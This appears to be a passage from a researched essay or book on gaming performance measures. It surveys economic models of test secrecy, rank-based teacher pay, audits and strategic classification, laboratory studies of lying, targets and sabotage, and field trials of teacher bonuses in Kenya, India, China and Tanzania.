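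The model does not require much commitment from the employer. Picking the formula after seeing the results produces even more balanced effort, because workers expect the task they concentrated on to be the one that pays less. But the employer must be able to measure both tasks. Random weights would not encourage the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example to foster curiosity and creative thinking, which are not tested. And if people can pad both measures, the insurance motive presumably gives them a reason to do so. Manheim adds that secrecy makes a measure seem less fair and weakens trust, and that the law sometimes requires transparency.

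### When it is better to announce the test

A test often covers only a small part of the syllabus, and if students don't know which part, they may study none of it. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this to placing police on a road. If there are few police and their locations are secret, drivers may speed everywhere. Announcing the locations at least stops speeding there.

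Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the test has 10 questions. Learning a topic takes a pupil 10 units of effort, and the penalty for failing a question is equivalent to 50 units. If the questions are secret, each topic has a 10% chance of coming up, so the expected penalty for neglecting it is 5 and pupils learn nothing. If the teacher announces the questions, pupils learn those 10 topics. With 30 questions, secrecy leads to more learning. The expected penalty for neglecting a topic is now 15, so pupils learn all 100 topics if the questions are secret, but only 30 if the teacher announces them.

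In general, with m questions on n topics, a learning cost V and a penalty K, the evaluator should announce the test when

(m/n)K < V < K

and keep it secret when V is below (m/n)K. If V is above K, neither policy works.

Topics and pupils differ in practice, so Lazear also considers announcing that the questions will come from one part of the syllabus. That part should be narrow when most of the material is hard to learn and wide when most of it is easy. This fits the way teachers give young children the words for a spelling test in advance but tell graduate students little more than the subject area.

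Lazear's pupils are risk-neutral and respond only to the average penalty, so secrecy cannot work on them through the insurance motive in Ederer and colleagues' model. His result also shows that an evaluation can pass one test of resistance to gaming and fail another. A pupil who learns 10 announced topics has learned more than one who learns none, so the goal has advanced, but a perfect score on those topics is no evidence that the pupil knows the other 90.

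### Paying teachers by rank

Education authorities could make coaching less useful by writing an entirely new test every year, but they usually want to compare scores between years, which requires some continuity in the questions. In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2011) propose a form of teacher pay that doesn't require this comparison.

The authority groups each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in similar classrooms. They all take the same test at the end of the year, and each pupil receives a percentile rank within the group. Each teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of their own pupils' percentiles. A pupil at the 70th percentile scored higher than about 70% of comparable pupils, so the teacher gets credit for winning about 70% of the contests with those pupils' teachers.

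The right prize per pupil is R/h, where R is the social value of a little more teaching per pupil and h is how much that teaching raises the chance of winning a contest. For example, if an extra hour is worth $5 per pupil and raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point, the difference between the bottom and top of the group should be worth $1,000. The extra hour then earns the teacher 0.005 × $1,000, or $5 per pupil, which equals its social value.

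Ranks depend only on the order of pupils who took the same test, so the authority can change both the questions and the format every year. Barlevy and Neal show why this matters with a simple model of coaching. Suppose an hour of coaching creates θ times as much real skill as an hour of good teaching, where θ is below 1, and also raises the score by a further μ without adding skill. Teachers coach if θ + μ is greater than 1, the score gain from an hour of good teaching. If θ is 0.3, they coach when μ is 0.8 but not when a less predictable test reduces it to 0.5. Coaching still raises scores on the new test, but by less than teaching does. Using ranks would not deter coaching if the authority kept using a predictable test.

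The scheme works only if the comparisons are fair and luck plays a large enough part in the results. If luck hardly mattered, a little extra effort would greatly improve the chance of winning, so the correct prize would be small, and a teacher might do better to slack off and give it up. Both strong and weak teachers also work less than they should if they know how their ability compares with their rivals', though a larger bonus may help.

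Paying by rank can also tempt teachers to collude. Because the bonus fund is fixed, teachers could collect the same total if they all worked less. Two teachers who knew they were competing against each other might agree to do this. If the authority named the pairs only after the test, teachers might lobby for a weak opponent. Barlevy and Neal therefore favour large anonymous contests, where they expect collusion to be less of a concern, though they do not model collusion. They also warn that competition within a school could discourage cooperation, and suggest that whole schools or year groups might compete instead.

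The scheme does not address outright cheating or skills that tests leave out. *Pay by Design*, a randomised trial in western China, found that it outperformed two simpler bonus schemes.

### One test for rewards and another for progress

Ranks used to set pay cannot show whether pupils are learning more than they did last year, because the average rank never changes. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues for measuring this with a separate test.

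If an agency wrote an entirely new test each year and scores rose, nobody could tell whether pupils had improved or the questions were easier. Agencies therefore repeat some questions or try them out on other pupils beforehand, and they write the rest to fixed specifications. In many systems a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test. These practices make scores comparable, but they also make it easier for teachers to coach pupils for the test.

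Neal's main illustration is the licensing exam for American accountants. The pass rate on its regulation paper rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the examiners changed the computer format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than 10% in a year before partly recovering in 2012. The examiners maintained that the standard for passing was constant, so a higher pass rate meant better-prepared candidates.

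Neal thinks preparation companies had learned to coach for the old format and then had to start again. This fits the rise, fall and partial recovery in pass rates. But an unfamiliar format could also have slowed candidates who had never taken a preparation course, and pass rates alone cannot separate the two effects.

Neal proposes a low-stakes test with repeated questions to track progress, and a high-stakes test with new questions and varied formats to rank pupils when deciding teachers' rewards. The second test would measure each pupil less reliably, but Neal considers this tolerable because a teacher's result averages over many pupils, which cancels out much of the error.

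Barlevy and Neal likewise read Campbell's law as a warning against using one measure for two purposes. A separate test for tracking progress would remove teachers' reason to coach for that test. But officials may still be tempted to make the published trend look good, so the two-test design also depends on who runs the progress test.

### Scores that allow for manipulation

Banks and universities cannot give everyone a new test each year, so they rely on existing information such as credit histories and school records, some of which is easier to manipulate than the rest. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2022) models an intermediary who combines several such features into one score. As Hennessy and Goodhart summarise the result in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), the intermediary gives some features less weight than their accuracy would justify, to deter manipulation, and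 gives others more, so that the score is correct on average. This extends Frankel and Kartik's case for underweighting a single score. It also eases the commitment problem, because a lender who sees only the combined score cannot go back to the weights that would encourage manipulation.

Hennessy and Goodhart ask whether an evaluator can fully correct for manipulation. Their evaluator uses past data that no one manipulated to build a formula for predicting some outcome, then publishes it. Future applicants raise their figures as far as is worthwhile for them. The evaluator knows what this manipulation costs them and chooses a formula that will predict correctly despite it.

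Suppose the formula gives one point for each unit of some feature, and raising the feature by a units takes effort worth ½a² points to an applicant. Every applicant then raises it by 1 unit, so every prediction is one point too high. The evaluator can keep the weight and subtract one point from every prediction.

The correction is different when the cost of gaming depends on the percentage change, as it may for a company's accounts. Suppose the honest data support a weight of 0.75. If the evaluator publishes a weight of 0.5 and the cost parameter is 1, companies raise the figure by 50%. A true value of 100 becomes 150, and 0.5 × 150 gives 75 points, the same as a weight of 0.75 applied to the honest figure.

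This works because manipulation takes everyone the same effort and the evaluator knows how much. If manipulation took applicants in the first example half the effort the evaluator believed, they would raise the feature by 2 units and the predictions would still be a point too high. If the effort differs between applicants, the evaluator again loses information, as Frankel and Kartik describe. Honest past data may also be hard to find where the stakes have been high for years.

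Applicants still manipulate the evaluation even when the evaluator corrects for it perfectly. In the first example, each applicant spends half a unit doing so and gains nothing overall, but anyone who stopped would score a point lower than the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart show that an evaluator who cares only about accuracy chooses larger weights than would be best for society, because the applicants, not the evaluator, bear this cost.

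### Making real effort the better choice

Some designs aim to make honest work the most effective way to raise a score. In 2020 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out when this is possible. In their model, people divide their effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more of the features an evaluator can see. The evaluator can induce an activity such as studying only if no combination of other activities produces features at least as good with less effort. When this condition holds, the evaluator can induce the activity by scoring people on a weighted sum of the features.

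A mixed assessment can resist gaming even when every part of it can be gamed, provided the useful activity helps with several parts at once and the shortcuts do not. Suppose an hour of study raises a pupil's test mark and homework mark by 3 points each. An hour of cheating in the test raises only the test mark, by 4 points, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, also by 4. If only the test counts, cheating earns more than studying. If the two marks are added together, studying earns 6 points an hour, while cheating and copying each earn 4. But if cheating and copying each earned 7 points an hour, studying would not be the best choice however the marks were weighted.

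Many decisions depend on a pass mark, which an evaluator can also adjust for gaming. Suppose a college wants every applicant whose true score is at least 50, and applicants will add up to 10 false points if that gets them in. With a pass mark of 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets in. With a pass mark of 60, applicants between 50 and 60 still falsify their scores, but those below 50 would need more than 10 false points and don't try, so the college admits exactly the people it wants. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, point out that the best rule may involve falsified scores, and cite earlier work on insurance-like contracts in which rules that prevent all falsification can do worse than rules that permit some. In the college example, however, the higher pass mark means that applicants between 50 and 60 have to cheat to get places they deserve, and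 an applicant with a true score of 55 who refuses to cheat is rejected.

Computer scientists study such problems under the name *strategic classification*. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who choose between manipulation and real improvement, which costs more but tends to raise the score further. The effect of either is uncertain. For example, suppose admission is worth 1, manipulation costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 10 points, and studying costs 0.3 and adds between 0 and 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. Applicants less than 4 points below the pass mark then do best to manipulate, those between 4 and 14 points below do best to study, and those further below do neither.

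Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold than one that does not, which can lead more people to improve. In the example, raising the pass mark by 5 points would lead someone who had been 2 points short to study instead of manipulating, but would lead someone who had been 12 points short to stop studying. The overall effect depends on how many people are in each position, and the firm must know this as well as the costs and likely benefits of both actions. They illustrate their results with partly synthetic data based on American credit scores, so their work does not yet show that real firms could set such a threshold accurately.

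### Audits and the inspection game

When people can simply invent results, the evaluator can check them. Suppose a false report gains someone G if nobody detects it and costs F if somebody does. With a detection probability of p, cheating gains (1 − p)G − pF on average. It does not pay if

p ≥ G / (G + F)

If G is $1,000 and F is $4,000, the probability of detection must be at least 20%. Lazear's model of tax audits gives the same condition, with a penalty that includes repaying the original gain. If audits catch only half of the false reports they examine, they must cover 40% of all reports to reach 20%. Raising F to $9,000 lowers the required probability to 10%, so fewer audits are needed.

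The condition assumes that people know the chance of detection, weigh the average gain against the average loss, and have no scruples. People who dislike risk or lying need less deterrence, and those who underestimate the chance of detection need more. Field trials of audits can show how people respond in practice.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator keeps auditing. If a 20% audit rate stops all cheating, the audits find nothing, and an evaluator who pays for each one has a reason to cut them. Once people notice the cuts, cheating becomes worthwhile again, and so does auditing. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. If the evaluator cannot commit to an audit rate, the game's equilibrium involves some auditing and some cheating.

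Suppose each audit costs the evaluator $100 and always detects a false report, and catching one is worth $1,000 to the evaluator. Auditing then breaks even when 10% of people cheat. Suppose also that cheating breaks even when the evaluator audits 20% of reports. At these rates, neither side gains by changing its behavior. Among 1,000 people, about 100 cheat, and the evaluator audits 200 reports and catches about 20 of the cheaters.

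Heavier penalties may not reduce cheating in this situation. Raising the penalty F from $4,000 to $9,000 halves the audit rate to 10%, but the share of people who cheat stays at 10%, because that share depends only on what an audit costs and what a discovery is worth to the evaluator. Cheaper audits would reduce cheating, and so would letting the evaluator keep the fines, because each discovery would then be worth more. But fines can also give the evaluator a financial interest in continued cheating. In Lazear's tax model, when there are too few auditors for secret audits to deter anyone, secret audits deter less fraud than announced ones but raise more money.

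In this model, an evaluator who could commit to auditing slightly more than 20% of reports would eliminate cheating. A law that fixes the audit rate might achieve this, or an independent auditor whose budget does not depend on how much cheating it has recently found. Either arrangement would have to stay in place through years when the audits appeared to waste money.

An evaluator can use these models to weigh the harm from gaming against the drawbacks of a new test, a lower weight or another audit. Eliminating gaming would usually require knowing exactly what other people find difficult, or promising to keep paying for checks that find nothing. Ministries and head offices seldom have that knowledge, and their future leaders can break the promise. Even an evaluator who had the knowledge and kept the promise might reasonably allow some gaming, as the college with the pass mark of 60 does.

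## Laboratory experiments on lying, targets and losing sight of the goal

The audit formula assumes that people cheat whenever they would gain from it on average. In a laboratory, researchers can make cheating profitable with no risk, then see how many people do it. Most of these experiments study falsification, because a false report is easy to compare with the truth. Some also test whether targets and competition increase falsification, or whether people rewarded for a measure forget what it stands for.

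### How much people lie when nobody can catch them

In the most common design, which Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives that many dollars. The researcher cannot tell whether any individual lied, but can detect lying in a large group from the average report, which would be about 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone lied as much as possible.

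Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 papers covering 429 versions of this experiment, some with coins instead of dice, and more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, participants took only about a quarter of the extra money they could have earned by lying, which for a die means an average report of about 4.1. The result hardly changed when payoffs were up to 500 times larger or when people repeated the task up to 50 times. In other kinds of lying experiment, however, the size of the reward seems to matter.

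The average combines people who behave very differently. Hardly anyone lies to earn less, so those who report the lowest-paying number are presumably honest. Honest people roll that number a sixth of the time, so multiplying the share who report it by six gives a rough estimate of the honest share. In their original experiment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi put this share at about 39% and estimated that about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the others seem to have lied to earn more, but without claiming the highest-paying number.

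Someone who cares only about money has little reason to tell such partial lies. Abeler and colleagues conclude from further experiments that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. A partial lie preserves some appearance of honesty, since the top number is the most likely to arouse suspicion.

### What the die rolls imply for the models

The audit formula predicts that everyone will claim a six when there is no chance of detection. Models that assume everyone games fully overestimate falsification, at least when the stakes are a few dollars. An evaluator who relied on them might pay for more audits than necessary.

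But even a modest amount of lying can make the top results in a ranking unreliable. Suppose 600 people roll a die, and 450 report honestly while the other 150 always claim a six. The average report is 4.125, so the group takes a quarter of the possible gain from lying, as in the pooled data. About 75 honest people report a six, along with all 150 liars, of whom about 25 really rolled one. That makes about 225 reported sixes, of which only about 100 are true. An evaluator who rewarded everyone reporting a six would therefore reward a false report more than half the time. Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this loss of information when people differ in their willingness to game a measure.

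The die-roll results are a poor guide to forms of gaming that require no lie, such as diverting effort or selecting cases, because people who are reluctant to lie may feel no guilt about these.

### Targets and near misses

People who roll a die have not worked for the result, but Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, studied people who had tried to reach a target and failed. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group had to do its best. The second had a target of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study could reach. The third had the same target and was offered a $2 bonus for each round in which they reached it.

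The students then checked their own work against a dictionary, with no time pressure, and recorded whether they had made at least nine valid words in each round. They put their workbooks and claims in separate sealed boxes, so the two seemed impossible to compare. The researchers could still match them, without learning anyone's name, because each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra round.

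| Group | Students | Rounds with nine valid words | Rounds claimed as successes | Students who overstated at least once | False claims when a student had eight words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 12.0% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Target only | 44 | 13.0% | 17.7% | 22.7% | 34% |
| Target and bonus | 53 | 24.3% | 33.3% | 30.2% | 48% |

False claims were most common when students had missed the target by a single word. Carelessness does not explain this well, because careless students should understate their results as often as they overstate them. Students told to do their best made both errors roughly equally often, but in both groups with a target, overstatement was clearly more common.

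Even with a bonus, about 70% of students never overstated their results. Students in the bonus group paid themselves from an envelope of cash, and all but one of those who took unearned money first recorded a result that would justify it. The exception took a single dollar for a round they had not claimed.

In the table, the bonus group's claimed success rate was 19.8 percentage points higher than that of the group told to do its best, and its real success rate was 12.3 points higher. About three-fifths of the apparent gain was therefore real. This estimate is rough, because the average number of valid words did not differ significantly between the groups. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the one-minute limit left people little chance to persist, which is how targets usually improve performance.

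The experiment does not establish that money made the lying worse, because the difference between the two target groups could easily be chance. The evidence that an unpaid target increases lying is not strong either, because it comes from a one-sided test that only just reached the usual standard of significance.

Other work supports the general finding that targets encourage dishonesty. Belle and Cantarelli (2017), in *What Causes Unethical Behavior?*, pooled 137 experiments on many possible causes of unethical behaviour and found that challenging performance goals increased it, while monitoring reduced it. A later experiment with 159 students, described in Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, also found more cheating under high targets.

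How people are rewarded also seems to matter. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon used a similar word game to compare a target bonus with a piece rate, which pays the same for every word, and with a prize for the best performers. Students overclaimed most under the target bonus, although real productivity was about the same under all three schemes. This fits Gibbons's argument for straight-line contracts, under which a single extra word never earns a whole bonus.

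The type of target may matter too. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, compared outcome goals, such as reaching a certain score, with learning goals, such as finding better ways to do a task. In laboratory and field studies, difficult outcome goals led to more unethical behaviour, while learning goals reduced it without lowering performance. Evaluators would probably find it harder to attach rewards or penalties to learning goals, though, because learning is harder to count.

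### Sabotage among competitors

People competing for a prize can also win by making their rivals look worse. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students, in groups of eight, prepare letters and hand-address envelopes for half an hour. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality. An experimenter did the same, and a US Postal Service letter carrier later provided an independent check.

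Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate and competed for a $25 prize for the most productive member of the group. In the ordinary version of this tournament, only the experimenter's assessment counted, but in another version the rivals' assessments counted too.

By the letter carrier's assessment, students produced the equivalent of 11.1 good envelopes each on the piece rate, 12.3 in the ordinary tournament, and 9.6 when rivals' assessments counted. The rivals put that last figure at 7.6. They underrated quality and also miscounted, mainly when the other student had produced more than they had. Even in the ordinary tournament, students marked each other down by about one envelope, though this could not affect anyone's pay.

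In the version that allowed sabotage, 40 students each assessed the output of seven rivals. A student who cared only about winning would have reported zero for every rival, but only 9 of the 280 assessments were zero. As in the die-roll experiments, people gamed the measure much less than they could have.

Real output fell more than most models of gaming would predict. Carpenter and colleagues think students worked less because they expected their rivals to misreport their work. Only 60% of students in this version expected an accurate report, compared with 89% across the whole experiment, and the drop disappears once the analysis allows for these expectations. But the researchers asked about expectations after the students had assessed each other. Some who had done little work or had cheated their rivals may have excused themselves by saying they had expected bad treatment.

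The ordinary tournament was not obviously a good bargain either. A group of eight produced about 9.4 more good envelopes and earned about $34 more, so each additional envelope cost about $3.67, compared with $1 under the piece rate.

The version published in 2010 reaches the same main conclusion, that tournaments raise effort only when there is no office politics. In another laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a larger gap between the winner's and loser's pay increased both effort and sabotage. Calling the destructive option "sabotage" reduced its use, which again suggests that people care how their conduct looks, if only to themselves.

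Competition in general, however, seems to make people only slightly less moral. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by about 0.09 SD.

The 45 designs also produced very different results, even though the researchers had assigned participants to them at random. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would *improve* behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, including the one with the envelopes, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. The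 envelope experiment is better evidence that sabotage can occur when rivals assess one another.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The student who claims a ninth word knows that there were only eight, but people can also misdirect their efforts because they have stopped noticing any difference between the measure and the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this *surrogation*. For example, a manager who is supposed to make customers happier may come to think of a satisfaction survey score as customer satisfaction itself, and choose whatever raises the score even when it makes customers less happy.

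In two experiments on managerial decisions, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was most common when pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy, and less common when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. People can easily let a single number stand in for a vague idea such as customer satisfaction. When they are given several imperfect numbers, they may be more likely to remember that none of them is the same as the idea being measured.

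Ordinary self-interest does not fully explain this behaviour. Participants kept favouring the measure when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when doing so cost them money, whereas someone gaming it deliberately would have stopped.

The difference affects which remedies are likely to work. A fixed wage solves the problem for the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but a teacher who has come to believe that test scores *are* learning may keep drilling pupils after the bonus ends. An audit wouldn't help either, because the scores are accurate and the teacher isn't hiding anything.

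Deliberate distortion can also turn into surrogation. In a 2019 study, Jeremiah Bentley found that people whose pay depended on one measure first distorted their decisions to suit it and then came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the real outcome, perhaps to justify what they had done. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the change in belief. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers were less prone to surrogation if they had helped to choose the strategy, but that just taking part in the discussion did not have the same effect.

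Paying people on several measures has some experimental support, which favours Campbell over Ridgway, who feared that several measures would confuse people. But these experiments concern honest misunderstanding and do not show that several measures are harder to game on purpose. Paul Black and colleagues later found evidence for Ridgway's view that a measure can influence people even when no reward depends on it. In their work, managers could begin to surrogate simply from seeing a measure. Tayler was an author of most of these studies, and more replication by unconnected teams would make the size of the effect clearer.

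### Small stakes, short experiments and retracted studies

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers who could gain a few dollars in an hour or less. A head teacher whose school may close has much more to gain from gaming a measure, but also risks their reputation. The pooled die-roll data suggest that larger payments alone do not greatly increase lying, but even the largest payments were tiny compared with the value of a career.

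How long people work together may matter more than how much money is at stake. Strangers who meet once cannot teach one another how to game a measure or gradually come to see gaming as normal. Belle and Cantarelli found that people behave less ethically after seeing members of their own group misbehave, and when dishonesty grows in small steps. Both are more likely over several years in an office or a school than in a half-hour envelope-stuffing experiment, so laboratory results may understate gaming where it has become customary.

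Research on dishonesty has had problems with falsified data. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a well-known 2012 paper, which had reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Outside researchers had shown that data in its field experiment, on mileage that drivers reported to a car insurer, had been fabricated. The original researchers had already failed to replicate the effect in 2020. Journals retracted several other papers on related subjects in 2023.

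The die-roll result is less vulnerable to this problem because it draws on 90 papers by many different teams, and no single dataset could change it much. A well-known experiment on moral reminders found that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but about two dozen laboratories repeated it for a 2018 report and did not find the effect. Belle and Cantarelli's pooled analysis, which appeared before that report, counts moral reminders among the things that reduce unethical behaviour. That result now deserves more doubt than the analysis's finding about targets.

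## Field trials that paid people by results

Volunteers in laboratory experiments don't have real duties, such as teaching pupils, that they might neglect to earn a bonus, and they don't have years to learn how the bonus works. Since the late 1990s, economists have also tested rewards in working schools and factories, usually choosing at random who could earn them. Most of these trials took place in primary schools in poor countries, where teachers' pay rarely depends on results and a fifth or a quarter of teachers may be absent on a given day.

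### What a second measure adds to random assignment

Scores may rise after schools join a bonus scheme because the schools that volunteered were already improving, or because the exam got easier across the district. Randomly assigning the bonus rules out both explanations. The schools with and without it are alike on average at the start, and their pupils sit the same tests, so any later gap too large to be chance is an effect of the bonus. But that gap could come from better teaching, coaching or falsified answers.

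To tell whether pupils learned more or only scored higher on the rewarded test, researchers add a measure that earns nobody a bonus. It may be a low-stakes test in the same subject, or a test in a subject outside the scheme, which can show whether teachers diverted effort from that subject. If scores on the unrewarded test rise too, pupils have probably learned more. If they stay flat, the gain may be confined to the rewarded test, and if they fall, teachers have probably taken time from other work.

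### Prizes for Kenyan schools

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of the schools, chosen at random. Some prizes went to the schools with the highest average marks in the district exams for grades 4 to 8, and others to the schools whose average marks improved most. Every teacher of those grades in a winning school got the same prize. Prizes ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21% to 43% of a typical month's pay.

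The charity thought some teachers might keep weak pupils away from the exam. It therefore counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave absentees 15 marks out of 100 in most subjects, less than the roughly 25 a pupil could expect from guessing every answer. This removed the reason to exclude weak pupils, but it also let a school raise its result just by getting more pupils to take the exam.

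By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 SD ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. In Glewwe and colleagues' breakdown, about two-thirds of this lead came from higher exam turnout. Turnout was 7 percentage points higher, and a pupil who sat the exam counted for about 2 SD more in the formula than one who was absent, which accounts for 0.14 SD. Pupils who sat the exam also scored 0.14 SD higher, but because only 59% of pupils sat it, this added 0.08 SD. The extra candidates were all already enrolled, and the dropout rate did not change.

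Higher turnout was not evidence of better teaching, though it did no obvious harm, and some pupils may have benefited from practising for the national exam that decides secondary school places.

The remaining third of the lead could have been learning. To check, the charity gave pupils a free test that had no bearing on the prizes. In the second year, the estimated effect on that test was −0.02 SD. Head teachers in the prize schools reported more exam preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework. Their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions, the format of the district exams, than on questions where they had to write in an answer.

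The lead on the prize formula fell to 0.03 SD in the year after the prizes ended. Much of the fall happened because exam turnout went back to normal, though people often cite it as a sign that the learning was shallow. Among pupils who sat the exam, the lead fell from 0.14 to about 0.08 SD, but the later estimate is too imprecise to show whether they kept or lost their gains.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

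*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 200 of the schools, teachers could earn a bonus of 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average maths and language scores improved, beyond a 5-point threshold in the first year. The bonus depended on the scores of the teacher's own pupils in half of these schools and on those of the whole school in the other half. The average bonus was around 3% of annual salary.

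After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which earned no bonus, so teachers had evidently not sacrificed these subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the gains in maths and language could explain the gains in science and social studies, and that language mattered more, presumably because a child who reads better can follow a science question more easily.

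The researchers also checked the rewarded tests for signs of coaching. Pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on new questions as on questions that had appeared in earlier tests, and about as much on unfamiliar problems as on textbook exercises. The one sign of coaching appeared in the second-year language test, where these pupils gained 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the others.

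As in Kenya, teachers in Andhra Pradesh were no more likely to come to school than before, but they gave pupils extra test preparation. In interviews, 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had specially prepared pupils for the tests, compared with 32% elsewhere, and 30% said they had set practice tests, compared with 14%. Such answers need some caution, because 75% of teachers in Kenya said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported no difference. The Indian teachers' answers are more credible because most of the practices they reported were associated with larger gains among their pupils.

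### Why the two trials came out differently

The design of a test probably affects whether teachers prepare students by teaching the subject or only the exam's format. Kenya's district exams were almost entirely multiple choice and closely followed the national exam. In Andhra Pradesh, a specialist firm wrote the tests. Most questions required a written answer, and about 30% put familiar material in an unfamiliar form, so drilling for these tests is harder to distinguish from teaching the subject.

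The reward formulas also differed. Kenyan teachers shared a prize that depended on about half a dozen colleagues and on rival schools' results, so one teacher's extra work might change nothing. An Indian teacher on an individual bonus earned more for each additional point. After two years, India's individual bonus had raised scores by 0.28 SD and its school-wide bonus by 0.15 SD. Kenya's formula also rewarded turnout heavily, while Indian teachers had little to gain from raising it.

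Both sets of results cover two years, so the length of the schemes explains less than it might seem to. But the Kenyan charity first announced its prizes for only one year, while Indian teachers heard that their bonuses would probably continue. Teachers who expect a scheme to last have more reason to spend time on reading or arithmetic that will improve results later.

Teachers' usual effort and pupils' starting skills may matter too. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that a bonus is safer where teachers do little without one, because the extra effort can outweigh the harm from misdirecting some of it. Teacher absence was about 20% in the Kenyan schools and 25% across India, so teachers' usual effort probably differed little. However, the Indian pupils were younger, and many were still learning to read, a skill that helps in every other subject.

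Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. In Kenya they checked the results with a different test in English and maths, whereas in India they used a test in other subjects. A scheme could inflate maths scores without harming science. Glewwe and colleagues also point out that some of the Indian science and social studies questions were multiple choice, so exam technique may have helped there too.

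The difference may also be due to chance. The Kenyan estimate of −0.02 SD has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.11, so the trial could have missed a modest real gain. By the usual standard, the estimate differs significantly from the Indian result for social studies but not from the one for science. No one randomly varied the test format, the pupils' age or the promised length of the scheme, so we cannot tell from the two trials which of these mattered most.

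### Paying by rank in China, Tanzania and Uganda

Pay for percentile rewards teachers when their pupils outrank others who started at the same level. It was supposed to draw out more effort than simpler formulas. *Pay by Design* reports a test of this in 216 primary schools in western China. Maths teachers in three groups of schools competed for cash, and the groups differed only in how teachers were ranked: by their class's average score, by its average gain over the year, or by percentile. The top prize was worth about one month's salary in some schools and two months' in others.

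Percentile pay raised maths scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, while the other two methods had no significant effect. Doubling the prizes made no significant difference. Teachers on percentile pay covered more of the curriculum, including more advanced parts, and their pupils were more likely to answer difficult questions correctly. This suggests the teachers taught more maths rather than just coaching exam technique, although a second test would provide more direct evidence.

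Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, compared percentile pay with a simpler scheme in 180 Tanzanian schools, 60 of which had no bonus. The simpler scheme paid teachers for each pupil who mastered a skill such as reading a sentence or adding, and paid more for harder skills. Average bonuses were about 3.5% of annual salary under both schemes.

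This trial has the closest match between a rewarded and an unrewarded test. Both covered very similar material in maths and Kiswahili, and pupils took them within a few weeks of each other. After two years, the skills scheme raised scores by 0.22 SD on the rewarded test and 0.095 SD on the unrewarded one. For percentile pay, the effects were 0.13 SD and 0.04 SD, and the 0.04 SD effect could easily be due to chance.

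More than half of each apparent gain therefore did not appear on the unrewarded test. Mbiti and colleagues attribute the difference to pupils trying harder on the rewarded test, because teachers had a reason to make them take it seriously. Cheating is unlikely, since outside staff ran and marked the rewarded test and randomly assigned its ten versions to pupils. If pupils did just try harder, the higher scores overstate how much they learned because of the bonus, but may better reflect what they can do.

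Teachers did not seem to neglect other work. Science scores were about 0.08 SD higher under both schemes, a difference that could be due to chance. Pupils' results did not bunch around the pass marks in the skills scheme, perhaps because each subject had several. In the second year, the share of pupils who had to repeat a grade in the skills-scheme schools was 3.3 percentage points lower, from a base of 14%. Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) report that a later and cheaper version of the Tanzanian programme also improved basic reading and numeracy, and that the gains did not differ systematically between weak and strong pupils.

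The skills scheme did at least as well as percentile pay, contrary to the theory. Its teachers knew exactly which skills would earn them money, whereas teachers on percentile pay could not easily predict how their pupils would compare with others across the country, and expected bonuses about 18% smaller. The Chinese result does not contradict this, because all three methods tested there ranked teachers against one another and none paid a known reward for a particular skill.

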